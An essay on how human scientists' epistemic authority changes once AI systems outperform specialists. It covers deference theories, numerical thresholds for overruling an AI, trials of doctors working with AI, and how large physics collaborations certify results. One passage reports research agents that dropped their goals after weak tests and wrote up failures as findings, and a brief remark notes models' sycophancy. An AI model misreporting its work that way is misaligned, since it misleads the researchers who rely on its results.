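# The epistemic authority of human scientists once AI systems surpass specialists

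## What scientific authority is and why AI puts it in question

Scientific authority is the standing that lets scientists settle which findings other people may rely on. Nearly everything a person believes about vaccines, earthquakes or the age of the universe depends on it, because hardly anyone can check such matters alone. Philosophers study it as part of testimony and social epistemology (the study of how people rely on one another for knowledge), while sociologists and historians study it as part of expertise. Most of this work assumes that the best judge of a scientific question is a person or a group of people. In 2026 that assumption stopped being safe in parts of mathematics and for some kinds of physics problems.

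Suppose a government office asks a number theorist whether a new theorem is correct, because a cipher depends on it. An AI system produced the proof, which is too long for her to read in her whole career. She has found no error in the parts she has read. She can honestly say only that the system produced the proof and is usually right. That may be very good advice, but the office could have looked up the system's record itself, and it is hard to say what her expertise has added.

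### Authority, expertise and dependence

An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed than you on a question that its word gives you strong reason to believe what it says. A slight advantage is not enough. In an example from Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022), a person who is right 78% of the time would not normally treat someone who is right 80% of the time as an authority. A source is also an authority only for particular people on particular subjects. For example, most parents are authorities on algebra for their small children but not for anyone else.

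Lange (2025) points out in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that an expert must meet a fixed standard of competence in the subject and also be better at it than most of the community. In *Experts*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann adds that an expert must get things right because she has more evidence than most people and reasons better from it. He argues for this condition with the case of Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but takes every question he is asked to his friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician. Max's answers are almost always true, but he is not a mathematician. The number theorist is an expert in her field, but on this one theorem she relies on competence that isn't her own, as Max does.

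Her failure to understand the proof is not quite the problem, because a source can be worth believing even if it cannot explain itself. Grundmann counts the Indian mathematician Ramanujan as an expert even though he saw correct solutions to hard problems without having proofs of them. This point helps the machine's case more than hers, since nothing in her answer comes from her own reasoning about the theorem. Philosophers disagree over whether an AI system is an expert or an instrument, but the gap in reliability exists either way.

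To defer to a source is to adopt its conclusion because the source holds it. Epistemic dependence is the broader condition of relying on others for beliefs whose full grounds one does not have. Such dependence is ordinary, and AI did not introduce it. No working scientist could follow the motto of the Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, which is "Nullius in verba", or roughly "take no one's word for it", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* translates it.

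Opacity is not new either. A process is epistemically opaque when a person cannot survey its relevant steps. The philosopher Paul Humphreys coined the term, and Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, describes it as being unable to follow the steps from input to output in time for whoever has to decide. Physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running many random trials, even though they were opaque in practice. AI combines opacity with dependence on others in a new way. A layperson who depended on a scientist could usually suppose that one person, or a few people between them, had examined the grounds for a claim, but there may be no such people for a long argument made by a machine.

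### Being reliable and being entitled to decide

Certification is the act by which a community's accepted checkers declare a finding fit to rely on. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) used the words "We hereby certify" about an AI-assisted proof. Certification requires not only a true belief but also someone with the standing to certify.

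Jäger distinguishes theoretical authority, which concerns what to believe, from practical authority, which concerns what others must do, and notes that the two often mix. A town gives the head of its fire department the power to command because she knows about fires. If a retired fire engineer at the scene understands a particular fire better than she does, his warning that the roof will fall is an excellent reason to believe it, but he still cannot order the street cleared.

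Physicists met a mild version of this in the autumn of 2026. *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 98%. Its first mark had been close to 90%, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026). To find out where the model had gone wrong, the organisers had it compare its solutions with the experts', which revealed small slips in the experts' work. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, admitted that one of the faulty solutions was his. The model was more reliable than the experts on those problems, but it was the physicists who rechecked the solutions and changed the marks.

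They could do that because each problem took a day's work. When nobody can retrace the steps, people still have the right to decide but lack the means to use it well. One response is to give that right to whoever or whatever is most reliable. Its reasoning is that the town chose its fire chief for her knowledge, so if a more knowledgeable candidate appears, the post should go to that candidate. The argument has force, but it overlooks the town's power to question the chief afterwards and dismiss her.

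### Why laypeople trust scientists, and what an AI system can match

A layperson usually cannot tell whether a specialist is right and has to rely on outward signs, the plainest of which is a track record. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible on a certain night, anyone can look up and check. Grundmann warns that this works only in some sciences, because much of what scientists establish never becomes visible to outsiders. He puts more weight on mutual criticism. When science works, the people admitted to it are trained, and they compete and find fault with one another. Their agreement is then some evidence that they are right, provided that they judge independently.

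Accountability is another ground for authority. In an account of testimony that Jäger describes and calls controversial, a person who tells you something takes on responsibility for defending it, and you may refer anyone who challenges it to her. She can also lose her reputation. The ability to answer questions is a further ground, and most people find it persuasive. Grundmann distrusts it because a quack may answer as smoothly as an expert.

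AI systems do best on track record, and may have done better than the published scores suggested. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports an audit of well-known physics benchmarks by physicists at Yale, who traced most of the "wrong" answers they examined to faulty reference solutions, bad grading or unclear questions. On the physics part of one hard exam, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after corrections, counting only the questions the auditors kept. Specialists were needed to find these errors. A track record also applies only to a particular version of a system, and companies replace versions within months.

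AI systems offer only some mutual criticism. One system can review another's output in minutes, but if both were trained on much the same texts, their reviews may not be independent.

AI systems lack accountability. A company can withdraw a model, but any penalty that matters falls on people. King (2026) expects machines to automate Nobel-quality discovery, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* still lists moral responsibility among the areas where human scientists remain superior.

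The language models of 2026 will defend an answer for as long as they are questioned, so Lange's complaint that AI systems return a verdict without giving reasons as humans do fits them less well than it fits image classifiers. His other complaint, that AI systems show few outward signs of being about to fail, fits them better. When a human specialist hesitates over a step, the listener knows where to look for a mistake. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Schliesser quotes, made a similar point about AI tools, which he said "do not rate their own confidence accurately".

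### An early statement, and the jobs at stake

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) described a world beyond this point in "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story in *Nature*. It is written as an editorial in a future scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Genetically altered "metahumans" now do the research and share it through a direct neural link that ordinary brains cannot use. Human scientists have turned to what the editorial calls hermeneutics, the interpretation of work beyond them. They decipher translated papers, take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them, and watch metahuman laboratories from a distance. Critics in the story compare this to researching how to smelt bronze when steel tools are available. The editor replies that interpretation still adds to human knowledge, and that humans may notice applications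 metahumans overlook. *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a post on the blog 4gravitons, already found the picture "oddly familiar".

The story leaves something out. Nobody in it asks whether the metahumans are right. The one experimental check that the editor reports is a check on a human reading of a metahuman text. So the story deals with explaining and hardly touches the rest of what scientists do for other people, which comes to at least seven jobs:

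1. Accepting a source's word, that is, judging when a person or a machine is good enough to believe without a full check.
2. Certifying findings, so that others can build on them.
3. Adjudicating when competent sources disagree.
4. Hearing challenges to accepted conclusions, including those from outsiders and from a minority of one.
5. Explaining results to colleagues, to officials who must act on them, and to the public.
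6. Training successors.
7. Keeping rival approaches alive in case the favoured one is wrong.

More capable machines affect these jobs to different degrees. The first job depends almost entirely on reliability. Certifying and adjudicating also require someone with the right to decide. The last two jobs determine whether anyone will be able to do the others in thirty years.

### How far AI had passed the specialists by December 2026

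AI has come a long way in parts of mathematics. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a foundational and previously unsolved problem, with the help of the company's model Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Anthropic's rival OpenAI has apparently solved more than 700 old problems, though Marshall (2026), in *Vitesse contre rigueur, comment l'IA change la recherche scientifique*, reports that mathematicians who examined some of the solutions found the reasoning opaque. He also quotes an open letter in which 28 Fields Medal winners describe solving problems as only a means to conceptual understanding.

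Physics was more uneven. Raju's agents did assigned calculations almost perfectly, but his paper also discusses why no agent had led a breakthrough in theoretical physics. Sous's essay *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) describes models that drift within a research project, forget what they have already established and struggle to find a worthwhile next step. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that a quantum gravity preprint a physicist wrote with heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had a mixed reception in November, and that one critic called it a "publicity stunt".

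People still had to step in at the laboratory bench. Inc. Russia describes a project in which Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one let AI systems choose a line of research in organic chemistry. The systems planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and a robotic laboratory ran them. Most of the reactions failed at first. Chemists found that some of the starting materials were incompatible and helped correct the conditions. The project produced 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues.

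Checking AI output now takes longer than producing it. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes a researcher who had two models draft a physics paper together, which took hours, while the human checking took weeks. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for verifying AI output. Schliesser concludes that genuine expertise will become more valuable as such output grows. That follows only as long as experts can do the checking, and the number theorist cannot check a proof she is unable to read.

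The clearest limit appeared in open-ended research. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (July 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and access to the open web. The researchers who had written those papers then graded the two results as they would a conference submission. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

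The agents handled the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired their own computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their opening hypotheses resembled the ones the human researchers had started from. But both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small and weak tests, and wrote up the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few unsuccessful signals that no usable signal exists.

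Automated reviewers had already raised many of the graders' objections, but they listed fatal ones alongside trivial ones. The agents gave them all about the same weight and responded by adding caveats. Anyone who certifies research has to be able to tell which objections are fatal, and these agents lacked that ability even though they could produce results.

The sample was small, at two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same respects. Both models had successors by December, and Kirgis and colleagues had said they would repeat the test on more papers with newer systems.

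## Deciding when to accept an AI system's word

The number theorist had no view of her own about the theorem, so she had nothing to weigh against the system's answer. Most specialists do have a view, which makes their position harder. Suppose a chemist thinks a proposed reaction won't give the intended product, but an AI system with a better record than hers on such questions predicts that it will. She could give up her view, keep it, or become less sure of it. Philosophers worked out the main options with human authorities in mind.

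### Replacing your own reasons or adding to them

The most deferential option is preemption, the view that you should let an authority's word replace your own reasons instead of adding it to them. The best-known defence of this view is the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012). *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains that she modelled it on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. For example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator agree to follow the ruling and to stop acting on the considerations the arbitrator has already weighed. If they counted those considerations again afterwards, the arbitration would have been pointless.

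The main argument for preemption, which Lange calls the track-record argument, is that if a source is right more often than you are, letting your own reasons move you away from its answers will lose you more true beliefs than it gains. Compromising between its view and yours will also lower your accuracy.

The comparison with political authority is imperfect. Jäger cites the philosopher Benjamin McMyler's observation that you can obey a command without trusting that it is the right one, but you can't believe what an authority tells you without trusting that it is true. The chemist could run the reaction because her laboratory requires her to follow the system, and still expect the reaction to fail. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* draws a related distinction between relying on experts and believing them on their authority. Much of what people call deference to AI may be reliance of this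 kind, which doesn't change the specialist's own opinion.

Preemptionists accept that people should sometimes reject what an authority tells them. If a doctor whose advice used to be sound tells you to take 4,000 pills a day, Zagzebski agrees that you should stop treating her as an authority. According to Jäger, Thomas Grundmann, another defender of the view, allows laypeople three checks that require no knowledge of the subject. They can check whether other authorities disagree, whether the supposed authority has made a logical mistake, and whether its claim has false consequences in some other field.

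Critics think these checks are too few. Jennifer Lackey worries that people who have learned to trust a corrupt authority, and have set their own reasons aside, have little left to help them notice the corruption. Jäger objects that preemption cuts people off from the grounds of their beliefs. For example, a student who replaces her half-finished proof with the thought "my professor believes it" is more likely to be right but knows less mathematics. In *The social fabric of understanding* (2020), Jäger and Malfatti argue that a crucial job of authorities is to foster understanding in their communities.

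Lackey and Jäger favour a total-evidence view, on which an authority's word is one weighty reason among the others you have. On this view, the chemist should shift her opinion a long way towards the system's answer while still giving her own evidence some weight.

### Lange's rule for AI

Lange thinks that some AI systems already qualify as authorities because they are reliable, they help their users, and the gap between them and their users resembles the gap between experts and laypeople. He adds that machines don't tire and that they improve faster than people. He also suggests that they are free of social and economic pressures, but this is doubtful because companies tune these products to please customers.

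But he rejects preemption for AI because he thinks opacity makes the usual objections to it stronger. One objection is that no authority has considered everything. Users of a machine that is nearly always right may assume that it has already considered their own reasons. The chemist may know that someone left the bottle of reagent open over the weekend, but the system can't allow for that unless someone tells it.

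This objection is stronger against an image classifier than against the language models of 2026, because the chemist can tell a language model the fact about the bottle and ask again. Lange himself recommends this. But language models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them (a fault called sycophancy). If the system changes its answer after the chemist has explained why she disagrees, she can't tell whether the fact or her disagreement caused the change. She would learn more by starting a new session and including the fact in a neutral description of the reaction.

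Lange's second objection extends Lackey's worry. A corrupt human authority leaves clues, such as inconsistencies or obvious interests, but an AI system may also control what its users see. This seems the most serious of his objections for research. If the same system chose the papers the chemist read last month, her own opinion is less independent of the system than it feels.

His third objection is that people who defer lose their own grounds for belief. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis has no other reasoning to replace it. This seems exaggerated for a single decision, since the doctor can write her reasons in the file and still act on the machine's answer. The loss is more plausible after years of deferring, during which she may lose her diagnostic skill.

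In place of preemption, Lange proposes that users defer by default but withhold or revisit their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

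A preemptionist could accept the first three conditions, because they concern whether the source deserves authority on this question. Only the last conflicts with preemption, because it lets the user weigh her own evidence about the question, and Lange doesn't specify how strong that evidence has to be. A chemist who looks hard enough can nearly always find something that the system may have overlooked, so without a threshold the rule permits her to overrule the system whenever she likes.

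Lange also believes that few existing systems meet his standard, which requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to detect problems. He thinks narrow medical-imaging systems that have been through rigorous clinical validation come closest. He wrote when AI still struggled with competition mathematics, which it no longer does, but his doubts were mainly about auditing.

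### Whether an AI system can be an expert

Some philosophers object to the whole discussion because they think an AI system is the wrong kind of thing to be an expert. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems don't have. But they think that when a person successfully makes a system part of her own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. A University of Zurich notice about the article, the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, summarises the position on machines alone slightly more generously, allowing them weak authority in certain contexts.

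Even if machines lack understanding, a chemist still has to decide whether to believe what an AI system says about a reaction. The system may be worth believing anyway, as a thermometer is. It is more useful to think of the person and the machine as a hybrid, because this directs attention to how well the person uses the machine. But the hybrid deserves more belief than the machine alone only if it is right more often, and experiments have repeatedly found that it isn't.

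In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Eloïse Boisseau (2026) disputes that human experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. She is responding to the argument that laypeople may trust AI systems in the same way they trust human experts whose reasoning they can't follow. In a talk at the Collège de France, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also criticized describing artificial systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses".

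Other surgeons can follow a surgeon's reasoning even when the patient can't, but perhaps nobody can follow a machine's. This is a good reason to resist comparing trust in machines to trust in surgeons. However, it shows only that opacity is no argument for trusting machines. It doesn't weaken the argument for trusting them based on a long and well-tested record of correct answers.

Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that Boisseau has misread the purpose of comparing AI to experts. People who make the comparison need not claim that AI is an expert, only that it could be a source of authority and trust. Majszak and Sartori add that something may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science: When Measurement Instruments Learn*, makes the compatible point that instruments that learn from data now make inferences scientists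 used to make themselves. This blurs the boundary between instrument and agent, even if nobody credits the instruments with much agency.

Rico Hauswald goes furthest in counting machines as epistemic authorities. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) reports Hauswald's view that something is an epistemic authority if facts about it indicate the truth of a claim strongly enough that you should believe the claim. The authority doesn't need to have beliefs or intentions. Bell objects that this reduces authority to mere reliability, since tree rings would then be authorities on the age of trees.

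The objection works against the definition as it stands, but a small change to the definition might answer it. A language model can answer new questions across a whole subject and adapt its answers to what the user needs, as human authorities do, whereas tree rings can only be used to answer one question about one tree. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that many people now treat generative AI as an authority in the way they treat clinicians, though they don't usually treat calculators, maps and clocks that way.

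Bell proposes that we stop redefining terms and reason about AI systems as if they were human witnesses, except where a relevant difference is obvious. A person choosing between two systems would then consider what she would consider with two human experts, including their track records, whether other authorities agree with them, and what biases they might have. Bell thinks the differences between people and machines don't affect this case. But one difference he lists, the training data, does affect it, because two systems trained on the same texts may agree without having reached their answers independently.

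Authority also depends on what someone wants to know. In *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, Kerasidou and Kerasidou conclude that medical AI offers statistical correlations, while doctors also want to know causes. A doctor can judge whether a lump is malignant without knowing the cause if the prediction is accurate enough, but may need to understand causes when choosing a treatment for an unusual patient.

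To decide whether to accept an answer, the chemist needs the system's record on questions like hers and a way to compare it with her own record. She doesn't need to settle whether the system is an expert. That question matters more for who is responsible if the answer is wrong. As Koskinen points out in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, trust in the full sense, unlike reliance, is usually thought to require someone who can be held accountable.

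### How strong the contrary evidence must be

Suppose the system is right about 95% of proposed reactions and the chemist about 80%, and that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. Out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions:

- Both are right on 760.
- The system is right and the chemist wrong on 190.
- The chemist is right and the system wrong on 40.
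- Both are wrong on 10.

The chemist and the system disagree on 230 of 1,000 questions. The system is right on 190 of those and the chemist on 40, so when they disagree, the odds are 4.75 to 1 in the system's favour. The chemist should overrule it only if she has evidence that is more than 4.75 times as likely to turn up if she is right as if the system is right.

The evidence has to go beyond what she normally has. The 80% already reflects her usual feel for reactions, so she can't count that again. The open bottle may qualify, because she doesn't normally have information like that. If exposure to air ruins this reagent nearly every time, the open bottle easily passes the threshold.

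Dividing the system's odds of being right by the chemist's gives the same number. A source that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1, one that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and 19 divided by 4 is 4.75. The chemist should therefore prefer her own answer on exactly those questions where she would be right more than 95% of the time, provided the system is no better than usual on them. If the system's accuracy rises to 99%, its odds are 99 to 1 and the threshold becomes about 25 to 1.

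These numbers also help to settle the dispute about preemption. On both views, the chemist should accept the system's answer when there is no unusual evidence. But a strict preemptionist would be 95% confident in every case, while someone who also counted the chemist's opinion would be almost 99% confident when the two agreed and only 83% confident when they disagreed. The chemist can use that difference to decide which reactions to test on a small scale before anyone orders a tonne of starting material. The track-record argument therefore supports adopting the system's answers, but not disregarding her own opinion.

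Preemptionists can reply that people misjudge their own evidence, which can lead to many more wrong answers. The chemist gets 950 answers right if she always follows the system, but 875 if she overrules it in a randomly chosen half of their disagreements. If she instead overrules it only when she notices a warning sign, the result depends on how well the sign tracks her being right. Suppose it is present in half of the 40 cases where she is right and a tenth of the 190 where she is wrong. The sign is then five times as likely when she is right as when she is wrong, which is just above the threshold. She overrules the system 39 times and is right in 20 of them, so she gets 951 answers right out of a thousand, one more than if she had always followed the system.

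Different assumptions can change the threshold considerably. In the table, the chemist's accuracy stays at 80%, and an "unfamiliar" question is one on which the system's accuracy falls to 70%.

| Situation | They disagree on | System is right in | Evidence needed to overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 95%, independent errors | 23% | 83% of these | 4.75 to 1 |
| System 99%, independent errors | 21% | 96% | about 25 to 1 |
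| System 95%, both wrong on 4% of questions | 17% | 94% | 16 to 1 |
| System 95%, a 1 in 10 chance that the question is unfamiliar | 25% | 76% | about 3 to 1 |
| System 99%, a 1 in 10 chance that the question is unfamiliar | 22% | 86% | about 6 to 1 |
| Question known to be unfamiliar | 38% | 37% | none: her answer is already the better bet |

The chemist's errors and the system's become dependent when both learned from the same flawed literature. She then makes most of the mistakes the system makes, so when they disagree she is rarely right. But mistakes they share produce no disagreement that could expose them, so shared errors do not make deference safer. About 1.3% of the answers they agree on are wrong when their errors are independent, compared with 4.8% when their errors are dependent.

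Unfamiliar kinds of questions matter most for the most accurate systems. At 99% accuracy, a 1 in 10 chance that the question is of an unfamiliar kind cuts the threshold from about 25:1 to about 6:1. So once a system is very accurate on its tests, a specialist can contribute more by judging whether a question resembles those tests than by trying to answer it better. This supports Lange's emphasis on domain mismatch.

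An overall accuracy figure can also mislead. If only 5% of proposed reactions work, a program that answers "no" every time is 95% accurate, even though it can't distinguish the reactions that work from those that don't. The chemist needs to know separately how often the system's "yes" and its "no" are right. And when a question has many possible answers, as most research questions do, she and the system can disagree and both be wrong.

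### What happens when people overrule

Psychologists studied this choice long before modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as success in training or reoffending after prison. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in all but about one study.

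Meehl allowed an exception, now known as the broken leg. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and his doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, anyone sensible would ignore the formula. The broken leg is good evidence for overruling the formula because it is rare, easy to verify and almost decisive, and because the formula did not account for it. The chemist's open bottle is similar evidence, but her general sense that a reaction "looks wrong" is not, however strongly she feels it.

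Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) brought together 136 comparisons of clinicians' judgments with mechanical predictions in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly did better in 63 of the studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 65. More experienced judges did no better against the formulas. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from interviews, where one would expect them to discover facts that a formula misses, such as a broken leg. So extra information isn't enough unless people also know how much weight to give it.

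These results are strong evidence against casual overruling, but they come from formulas that used a handful of variables. A language model can read the whole case file, including the note about the broken leg, so the exception narrows to facts that nobody has given the system.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) analysed 106 experiments, published from 2020 to mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. It did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing the AI's mistakes.

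The systems in those experiments are now obsolete, and many of the tasks were simple. But progress since then has moved more tasks into the group where adding a person made results worse, so the finding gives no reason to expect that human review will automatically improve a superhuman system.

Trials with doctors show that results depend heavily on how doctors and AI systems work together. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave difficult written cases to 50 physicians, half of whom could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who could use GPT-4 therefore gained almost nothing from a system that outperformed them, though part of its lead may come from the researchers' more careful prompts.

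A later trial, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), imposed more structure. Seventy clinicians and an AI system assessed cases separately, and the system then wrote a comparison of where the two assessments agreed and differed. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, against 75% for those with conventional resources. The system alone scored 90%, but its lead over the teams could have been due to chance. The structure brought clinicians much closer to the system's level, but there was no sign that the teams did better than the system alone.

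The opposite failure appears in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), by Qazi, Ali and colleagues. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, advice from ChatGPT on six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six. Those physicians scored 73%, against 85% for the rest, so their training did not fully protect them from bad advice. But the test was harsh, because the advice was wrong in half of the cases. A doctor who accepts nearly everything from a system that is wrong 5% of the time may be behaving sensibly, yet she would also do badly on this test.

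All these trials used cases with known answers and models that companies have since replaced. A chemist doing new research often has no known answer to check against, so it may take her months to find out whether she was right to overrule the AI system.

### Rubber-stamping and reflexive overruling

A low rate of overruling doesn't prove that a specialist is rubber-stamping an AI system's answers, because she should rarely overrule a system that is 99% accurate. A better test is to have her write down her own answer before she sees the system's. A specialist who is right 80% of the time must disagree with a system that is right 95% of the time on at least 15% of yes-or-no questions, however their errors are related. If her written answers differ from the system's on only 5%, either she has become much more than 80% accurate or she is no longer forming her own opinion.

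Planted errors are another test, as long as they are rare and resemble the system's real mistakes. It is also a bad sign if a reviewer can't say what would have led her to reject an answer, or if the only reason she gives for accepting it is that the explanation was convincing. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* connects displays of step-by-step reasoning with users deferring to the system and believing it is their intellectual superior. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (2026) similarly distinguishes between being present in an automated laboratory process and being meaningfully engaged in it.

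A specialist overrules an AI system reflexively when she rejects its answers out of habit or pride. The simplest sign is her record. If she is right less than half the time when she overrules the system on yes-or-no questions, she would do better never to overrule it on them. Her reasons are a quicker clue. An objection like "it doesn't really understand chemistry" applies to every reaction, so it can't show which answers are wrong, as a specific reason like "the bottle was open" might. Other signs are that she checks only the answers she dislikes, or overrules just as often after a much better version of the system arrives.

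An employer can lead its scientists to accept an AI system's answers too readily or to reject them too readily. If a laboratory blames its chemists for wrongly overruling the system but never for accepting a wrong answer, they will learn to approve everything. They will learn to object if the laboratory treats every acceptance as a sign that they aren't needed.

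## Vouching for results no single person grasps

The chemist could have run the reaction to find out who was right. But some results are too large for one person to check in a lifetime, and scientists were certifying such results long before they had AI systems.

### Laypeople in their own field

The philosopher John Hardwig, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), used the example of a particle physics paper with 99 authors. They had fired a beam of high-energy light into a chamber of liquid hydrogen and looked for short-lived "charmed" particles. One of them, William Bugg, told Hardwig that preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. The team then split into five groups, which looked through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 promising events and isolated 47 that involved charm. One group spent about 60 person-years on a third of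 the data. If the others worked at the same pace, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years.

Many of the article's authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. They were all experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory if the result had made that necessary. Most theorists couldn't have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

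Hardwig argues that if Ann has good evidence for a claim, and Bob has good reason to think that she does, then Bob has good reason to believe the claim, even if he has never seen the evidence and couldn't follow it. Laypeople depend on experts in this way. His more surprising point is that experts depend on one another in the same way within their own fields, and he observes that most footnotes are appeals to authority. He adds that a chain of such appeals must end with someone who has the evidence.

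In a second article, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he stressed that Bob must believe Ann is honest and careful as well as competent. In a passage Koskinen quotes, he called the trustworthiness of a research community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

Trust explains why one physicist may accept another's number, but not why a result that depends on so many people is usually right. For that, a large collaboration needs checks as well as honest members. Suppose a result depends on 100 separate contributions, and each has a 1% chance of containing a mistake that would ruin it. If the mistakes are independent, all 100 contributions will be sound only 37% of the time. If checking catches nine mistakes in ten, that rises to about 90%. If a second team repeats the work equally carefully with its own equipment, the chance that both teams are wrong is below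 1%, and even then their results would agree only if both were wrong by a similar amount.

### How 5,154 authors signed one paper

In May 2015 the physicists of ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, published *Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass* in *Physical Review Letters*. It had 5,154 authors, and the list of their names and institutions filled 24 of its 33 pages. The physicists measured the mass as 125.09 GeV (a unit particle physicists use for mass), with an uncertainty of about 0.2%.

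The members first divided the work. Some maintained the sensors, while others calibrated them against particles of known mass. Others wrote the software that selects, in a fraction of a second, which collisions to record. Much smaller teams used all of this to measure the mass. Each group passed on its product with a stated uncertainty, so the next group needed to know how far to rely on it and whom to ask about it, but not how to make it.

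Internal review came next. In experiments of this kind, the analysis team writes a long internal account of its method, and the collaboration appoints reviewers from members who did not do the analysis. Once the reviewers are satisfied, a draft goes to the whole collaboration. Any member may comment, and the team has to reply. The leaders then approve the paper and send it to a journal. Members earn a place on the author list through service to the experiment, so many who sign a paper have done no work on that measurement. A member who objects to a paper can ask to be left off its author list.

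Blind analysis guards against the tendency of even honest people to stop looking for mistakes when the answer looks right. In their 2012 search for the Higgs boson, CMS physicists did not look at the data in which it was most likely to appear until they had fixed their procedures and their reviewers had approved them.

The last check was to compare the two experiments. ATLAS and CMS have different detectors and separate staff, and each team measured the Higgs boson's mass using both its decays into two photons and its decays into four lighter particles (electrons or muons). In ATLAS, the two-photon decays gave a mass 1.5 GeV higher than the four-particle decays, a gap that had earlier led to speculation about two Higgs bosons. In CMS, the two-photon decays gave a mass 0.9 GeV lower. Because the gaps were in opposite directions, chance was a better explanation than a second particle. But the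 experiments were not fully independent, because they shared an accelerator and relied on many of the same theoretical calculations.

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina spent years watching physicists at CERN, including some who were planning ATLAS, and compared them with molecular biologists in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999). In the biology laboratories, a project belonged to a particular person, whereas at CERN, the many meetings and status reports spread knowledge so widely that the experiment itself seemed to be the author. But these formal procedures had not replaced personal trust, and she found that physicists talked constantly about whose work they could rely on.

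### A planted signal and a loose cable

Physicists have also tested such procedures by planting false results. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, measures tiny movements of mirrors. LIGO's leaders allowed a few people to move the mirrors secretly, just as a passing gravitational wave would. In September 2010 a strong signal appeared, which members called the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major. The members spent six months on it, estimated that noise would imitate it only about once in 7,000 years, and drafted a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011 the leaders told them that the signal was fake.

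The collaboration had passed, because its procedures ought to find a good imitation of a gravitational wave. An injection in 2007 had gone less well. The sociologist Harry Collins, who followed the work closely, describes in *Gravity's Ghost* how members noticed that signal but did not feel able to claim it. Both exercises tested whether LIGO's members would miss a real wave or persuade themselves that it wasn't one. They could not show whether members would recognize a false signal caused by faulty equipment.

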